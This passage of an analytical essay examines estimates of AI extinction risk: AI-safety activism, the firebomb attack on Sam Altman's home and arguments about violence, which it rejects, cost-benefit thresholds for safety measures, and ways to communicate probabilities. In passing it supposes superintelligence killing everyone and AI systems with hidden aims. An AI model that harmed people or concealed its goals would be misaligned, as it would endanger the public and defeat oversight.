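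For the other trial, Stop AI planned a *necessity defence*, in which defendants argue that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Proving a high p(doom) would not be enough, because defendants in California must also show that there was an emergency and that they had no adequate legal alternative. Blocking a door delays some employees for a morning, so it is hard to argue that it prevents extinction or that nothing lawful would work as well.

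Another member went on hunger strike for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters in autumn 2025. The strike drew press coverage, but Anthropic continued building AI. Kaufmyn says the group is now turning from company executives to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

### An attack, and the argument about violence

Prosecutors allege that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. In his writings he warned of "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives, according to court filings described in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report.

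He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI, was having a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone, according to WTOP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court then set a preliminary hearing for August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so no court had yet decided what he intended. The filings, if accurate, show that he feared extinction, but they don't establish that this fear, rather than his illness, led to the attack. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reported in April that the trigger was still unclear.

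Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Future of Life Institute said that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate. PauseAI also condemned the attack. It said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum, none of which explicitly called for violence.

Lehane's complaint reflects a worry that near-certain doom seems to justify almost anything. If extinction would kill eight billion people, an act that lowers the risk by just 0.001 percentage points saves 80,000 lives in expectation, whether the risk starts at 10% or 99%. But a higher starting figure makes the harm done by the act look smaller. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 99% sees only a 1% chance that anyone will be alive after that to suffer the consequences of what he does,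 compared with 90% if he put the risk at 10%.

The calculation assumes that violence would lower the risk, which is very doubtful. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and any of them can replace an executive. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, which requires support from governments and the public, and an attack makes that support harder to win. High stakes also increase the expected harm if the assumption is wrong. If an attack has a one in three chance of lowering the risk by 0.001 percentage points and a two in three chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected result is about 27,000 more deaths, plus anyone the attack kills directly.

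Another reply is that many ethical views forbid killing people even when the expected results look good. Anyone who has reached a 99% estimate by trusting a single argument has also probably given too little weight to the chance that the argument is wrong and the killing would serve no purpose.

Yudkowsky rejects violence by individuals. Critics often point to his 2023 essay in *Time*, which said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how governments might enforce a treaty as a last resort, not calling for private citizens to attack anyone, though people can reasonably find the proposal dangerous.

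### Whether extremists help or hurt moderates

Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its *radical flank*. It can make moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredit everyone who shares the cause.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found the first effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments about the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 people in total. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Every version described the moderate group the same way, but the group seemed less radical when compared with the one using radical tactics. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

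Real violence has reduced support for a protest movement. In 2016, a riot broke out in Barcelona while interviews for a survey in Spain were under way. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed before and after the riot, and found that support for the 15-M movement was 12 percentage points lower afterwards.

The results are compatible, because the experiments measured support for a separate moderate group and the Spanish study measured support for the movement as a whole. A radical flank can therefore help moderates only if the public can tell the groups apart. The public is unlikely to do so in AI, because the suspect in the Altman case had posted on PauseAI's forum, and industry-funded political groups call everyone from safety researchers to Stop AI "doomers". Nobody seems to have run these experiments with AI groups.

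### Whether the number drives the activism

No study appears to have shown that a person's stated probability, rather than personality or friendships, leads them to activism. The closest is a survey by Billet and colleagues, in which beliefs about the end of the world still predicted people's responses to global risks after controlling for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. But the researchers measured how near the end felt to people and which policies they supported. They did not ask for anyone's p(doom) or whether they had ever joined a protest.

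Research on other movements suggests that friendships strongly affect whether people act on their views. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Those who went had similar views to those who withdrew, but they had closer ties to other participants and belonged to more organisations. The AI safety movement is small and sociable, and many of its members live in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the same could easily be true of it.

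Activists' estimates don't suggest that near-certainty is necessary to motivate them. Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, puts his at about 40%, and the median at the Summit on Existential Security, whose attendees mostly work on these risks, was 25%. About half of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave at least 10%, but few of them have left the field in protest.

An experimenter could randomly assign people to read that the risk is 10% or 99%, then count how many from each group attend a march. Since so few people march at all, the experiment would need a huge number of readers to detect even a large difference.

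## Which decisions depend on the number, and how to state it

A higher estimate of extinction risk may change what people should march for, whether or not it gets more of them to march. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 95% could agree on most safety measures but disagree about whether anybody should build superintelligence.

### A threshold for each measure

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of a risk p, and the catastrophe would mean a loss of L. If only expected costs and benefits matter, the measure is worth taking when

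p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the risk above which the measure is worth taking, C ÷ (r × L).

US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, so the loss of all of the about 340 million Americans comes to $3,400 trillion. The table applies the formula to four measures with made-up costs and effects. Most of the cost of the delay and the ban comes from people going without the benefits of AI.

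| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth taking above | At 2% | At 20% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing standards | $10 billion | 1% | 0.03% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large safety research programme | $1 trillion | 30% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten-year delay | $100 trillion | 50% | 5.9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent ban | $1,000 trillion | 90% | 33% | No | No | Yes |

People can support the first two measures without settling whose figure is right. Someone who values future generations might set L a thousand times higher, which would lower the ban's threshold to 0.03%. But future generations would also miss the benefits of AI, so the estimated harm from the ban would rise too.

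Compared with the research programme, the ban removes another 60% of the risk and costs another $999 trillion, so a government choosing between them does better with the ban only if the risk is above about 49%. If research could remove 80% of the risk instead of 30%, the ban would never be the better choice, even if doom were otherwise certain.

A high p can also go with a low r. Someone may put doom at 95% because she thinks safety research hardly works. If she expects the programme to remove 2% of the risk, she expects it to lower the probability of doom by 1.9 percentage points. Her colleague, who puts doom at 20% and expects the programme to remove 30% of the risk, expects a reduction of 6 points. He has more reason to fund it, although he is much less worried.

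Nobody knows r for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a regulator who caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and promises that no AI milestone will arrive more than a year late. In Gan's main scenario, catastrophe is 75% likely at full speed, and safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. That takes at least 17 months with all of the company's computing power, and development may last at most 30 months. If research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break either the risk cap or the deadline. The regulator couldn't tell from the 75% figure which case it was in.

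### Whether 2% and 17% call for the same policy

Some people think a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for much the same policy, because both are intolerable and governments should try to make them hundreds of times smaller. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* extends this to any estimate from 1% to 99%. It argues that 1% is already enough to make AI the largest existential risk, and that people should try as many safety projects as possible whatever the figure. This view is attractive if, as *AI as Normal Technology* argues, nobody can estimate the figure reliably.

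A reader who works on setting priorities replied that a credible figure would be worth more than spending billions of dollars on risk reduction. For example, whether a country should race to build AI first depends on whether an accident or a rival getting there first is the greater danger. Whether a halt is worth its costs also depends on the number. In the table above, the ten-year delay is worth taking at 17% but not at 2%.

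The view that the figure hardly matters is most convincing for spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and that spending can remove at most half of the risk. Even counting only people alive today, the best amount to spend in his model is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk over the next ten years is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that people don't have to believe the probability is 90% to want to do something.

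At 0.1%, however, the best amount is zero, because the money would save too few lives in expectation. About a third of Jones's 10 million simulations, which used risks between 0% and 2%, also gave zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. So disagreements about low probabilities matter most for the safety budget. The superforecasters' median of 0.03% for extinction by 2050 would probably justify no spending in this model, while the AI experts' 1.1% would justify a great deal. People who put the risk at 20% and people who put it at 95% would both want to spend far more than anyone does now, unless they thought the money would be wasted.

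### How much risk to accept for growth

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), studies whether to use AI at all. It begins with a model in which people choose how many years to run an AI. Each year they run it raises consumption by about 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, another year of it therefore brings them an expected loss worth 6% of consumption and a gain of 10%, so they keep the AI running. As they get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and they stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% from the start, and they would never switch the AI on.

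How soon they stop depends on their *risk aversion*, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people run the AI for 40 years. By then they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. When the coefficient is 2, consumption can only raise wellbeing up to a ceiling, and people stop after four and a half years. By then they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

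In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. The AI then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and it may also halve the death rate or make everyone infinitely rich immediately. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that people should accept.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
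| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Infinite consumption makes little difference in the lower two rows because of the ceiling. At a coefficient of 2, it would raise a person's wellbeing by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would provide part of that anyway. Longer lives don't lose their value in the same way, so the prospect of living longer justifies a much larger gamble.

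With a coefficient of 2, people should accept a 2% risk for faster growth but refuse a 20% risk. If AI would also halve the death rate, they should accept either risk. People should refuse a 95% risk in every case in the table. The decision therefore depends heavily on the risk estimate, but also on people's tolerance for risk and what they expect to gain. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones notes that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

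Jones doesn't offer these thresholds as policy advice. His model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gets a far higher threshold by considering only the life expectancy of people alive today. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average, and medicine developed by superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching superintelligence then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. On this reasoning, people should accept a 95% risk but not a 99% risk, so the decision can depend on the difference between two near-certain figures.

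That result assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year and their yearly chance of dying is constant, the threshold falls to about 44%. The result also gives no weight to people not yet born. In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. This delay is longer when the initial risk is higher, but it can be shorter when safety progress is very slow, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk.

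Governments also have to consider their rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which a country switches from racing to pausing when losing control of AI would be harmful enough. The leading country may reach that point while the one behind still sees a chance to overtake it.

### Ways of stating a risk

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in three chance that governments will agree to a treaty on superintelligence. She puts the probability of human extinction by 2050 at 5% with the treaty and 50% without it, so her overall estimate is 35%. She could present these estimates to the public in several ways.

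| Format | Example | What a listener learns | What a listener can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | "35%" | Her overall credence | How unsure she is, and what the figure depends on |
| Range | "10% to 60%" | How unsure she is | Which part of the range she finds most likely |
| Conditional pair | "50% without a treaty, 5% with one" | How much she thinks a treaty would help | How likely she thinks a treaty is |
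| Verbal scale | "About as likely as not" | Roughly how large the risk is | Whether she means 35% or 65% |
| Observations | "50% if nobody can detect hidden aims in AI systems by 2030, 25% if somebody can" | What evidence would change her mind | Her present figure, unless she says how likely each result is |

The conditional pair is the most useful for anyone deciding whether to support the treaty, because the difference of 45 percentage points is the p × r used in the threshold calculation. But whoever gives the two estimates should make sure the difference describes the effect of the treaty. Governments might be more likely to sign a treaty if AI companies were already being careful, and then part of the 45 points would be due to the companies.

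A point estimate is the easiest to repeat and to compare with other people's. A range shows more of her uncertainty, and audiences in the experiments on trust accepted numerical ranges well, but a listener may not know whether 60% is the highest figure she considers possible or just the highest she considers reasonable. The list of observations takes the longest to explain, but only this format lets listeners check before 2050 whether she changes her mind when she said she would.

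Verbal scales avoid false precision but are easy to misread. In a 1951 report, American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of those responsible for the report, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines its probability terms numerically. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested how the public in 24 countries reads these terms. People generally took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought people's interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions.

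If readers treat warnings about AI the same way, "very unlikely" will sound too alarming and "almost certain" not alarming enough. Even readers who know the definitions can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 0.01% or 10%, and those probabilities justify different policies under almost any of the calculations above. Anyone using such a term should put a number next to it.

### Rewriting a near-certain claim

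Take the claim "AI is almost certain to kill us all". Someone who believes it because of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument could say this instead:

> If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, I think there is about a 95% chance that no human will be alive ten years later. My main doubt is that a system trained on human writing might care about people enough to keep some alive.

The event is now extinction, not permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki point out could happen while people survive and even prosper. The period is the ten years after somebody builds superintelligence, and the condition is that they build it with methods like today's. A listener who disagrees can start with the stated doubt instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous in general.

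The rewritten claim is also 44 words long, while the original is eight. Most people will ignore the longer one or shorten it, as journalists did with Hubinger's post. The speaker can limit what gets lost by writing a short version herself, such as "Superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone." That version has ten words and keeps the event and the condition, but it omits the time period and the doubt.

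### The case for blunt speech

Careful language can mislead people as badly as exaggeration. If a researcher believes that doom is 90% likely but tells an interviewer that AI "raises serious questions", he leaves the audience with a much lower estimate than his own. Judging by the IPCC tests, some of them would still underestimate his figure if he said "very likely". People also don't expect every warning to include a probability. Someone who smells gas in a building, for example, shouts at everyone to get out.

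Shouting is right in that case partly because leaving the building is such a small burden that it is worth doing even at a 2% risk of an explosion. Some demands about AI, such as independent safety tests, would also impose little burden. A permanent ban on superintelligence is more like demolishing the building, and its residents could reasonably ask how sure she is that it would explode.

A warning can be blunt without a high number. "There is a one in five chance that this kills everyone, and the government should stop it" is blunt, and it is accurate if the speaker believes it. If he says 99% instead, he gains little when the measure he wants requires only a small sacrifice, because it would be worth taking at 20% anyway. When the sacrifice is large enough for the difference to matter, he is getting people to accept something they might have refused if he had told them what he believed.
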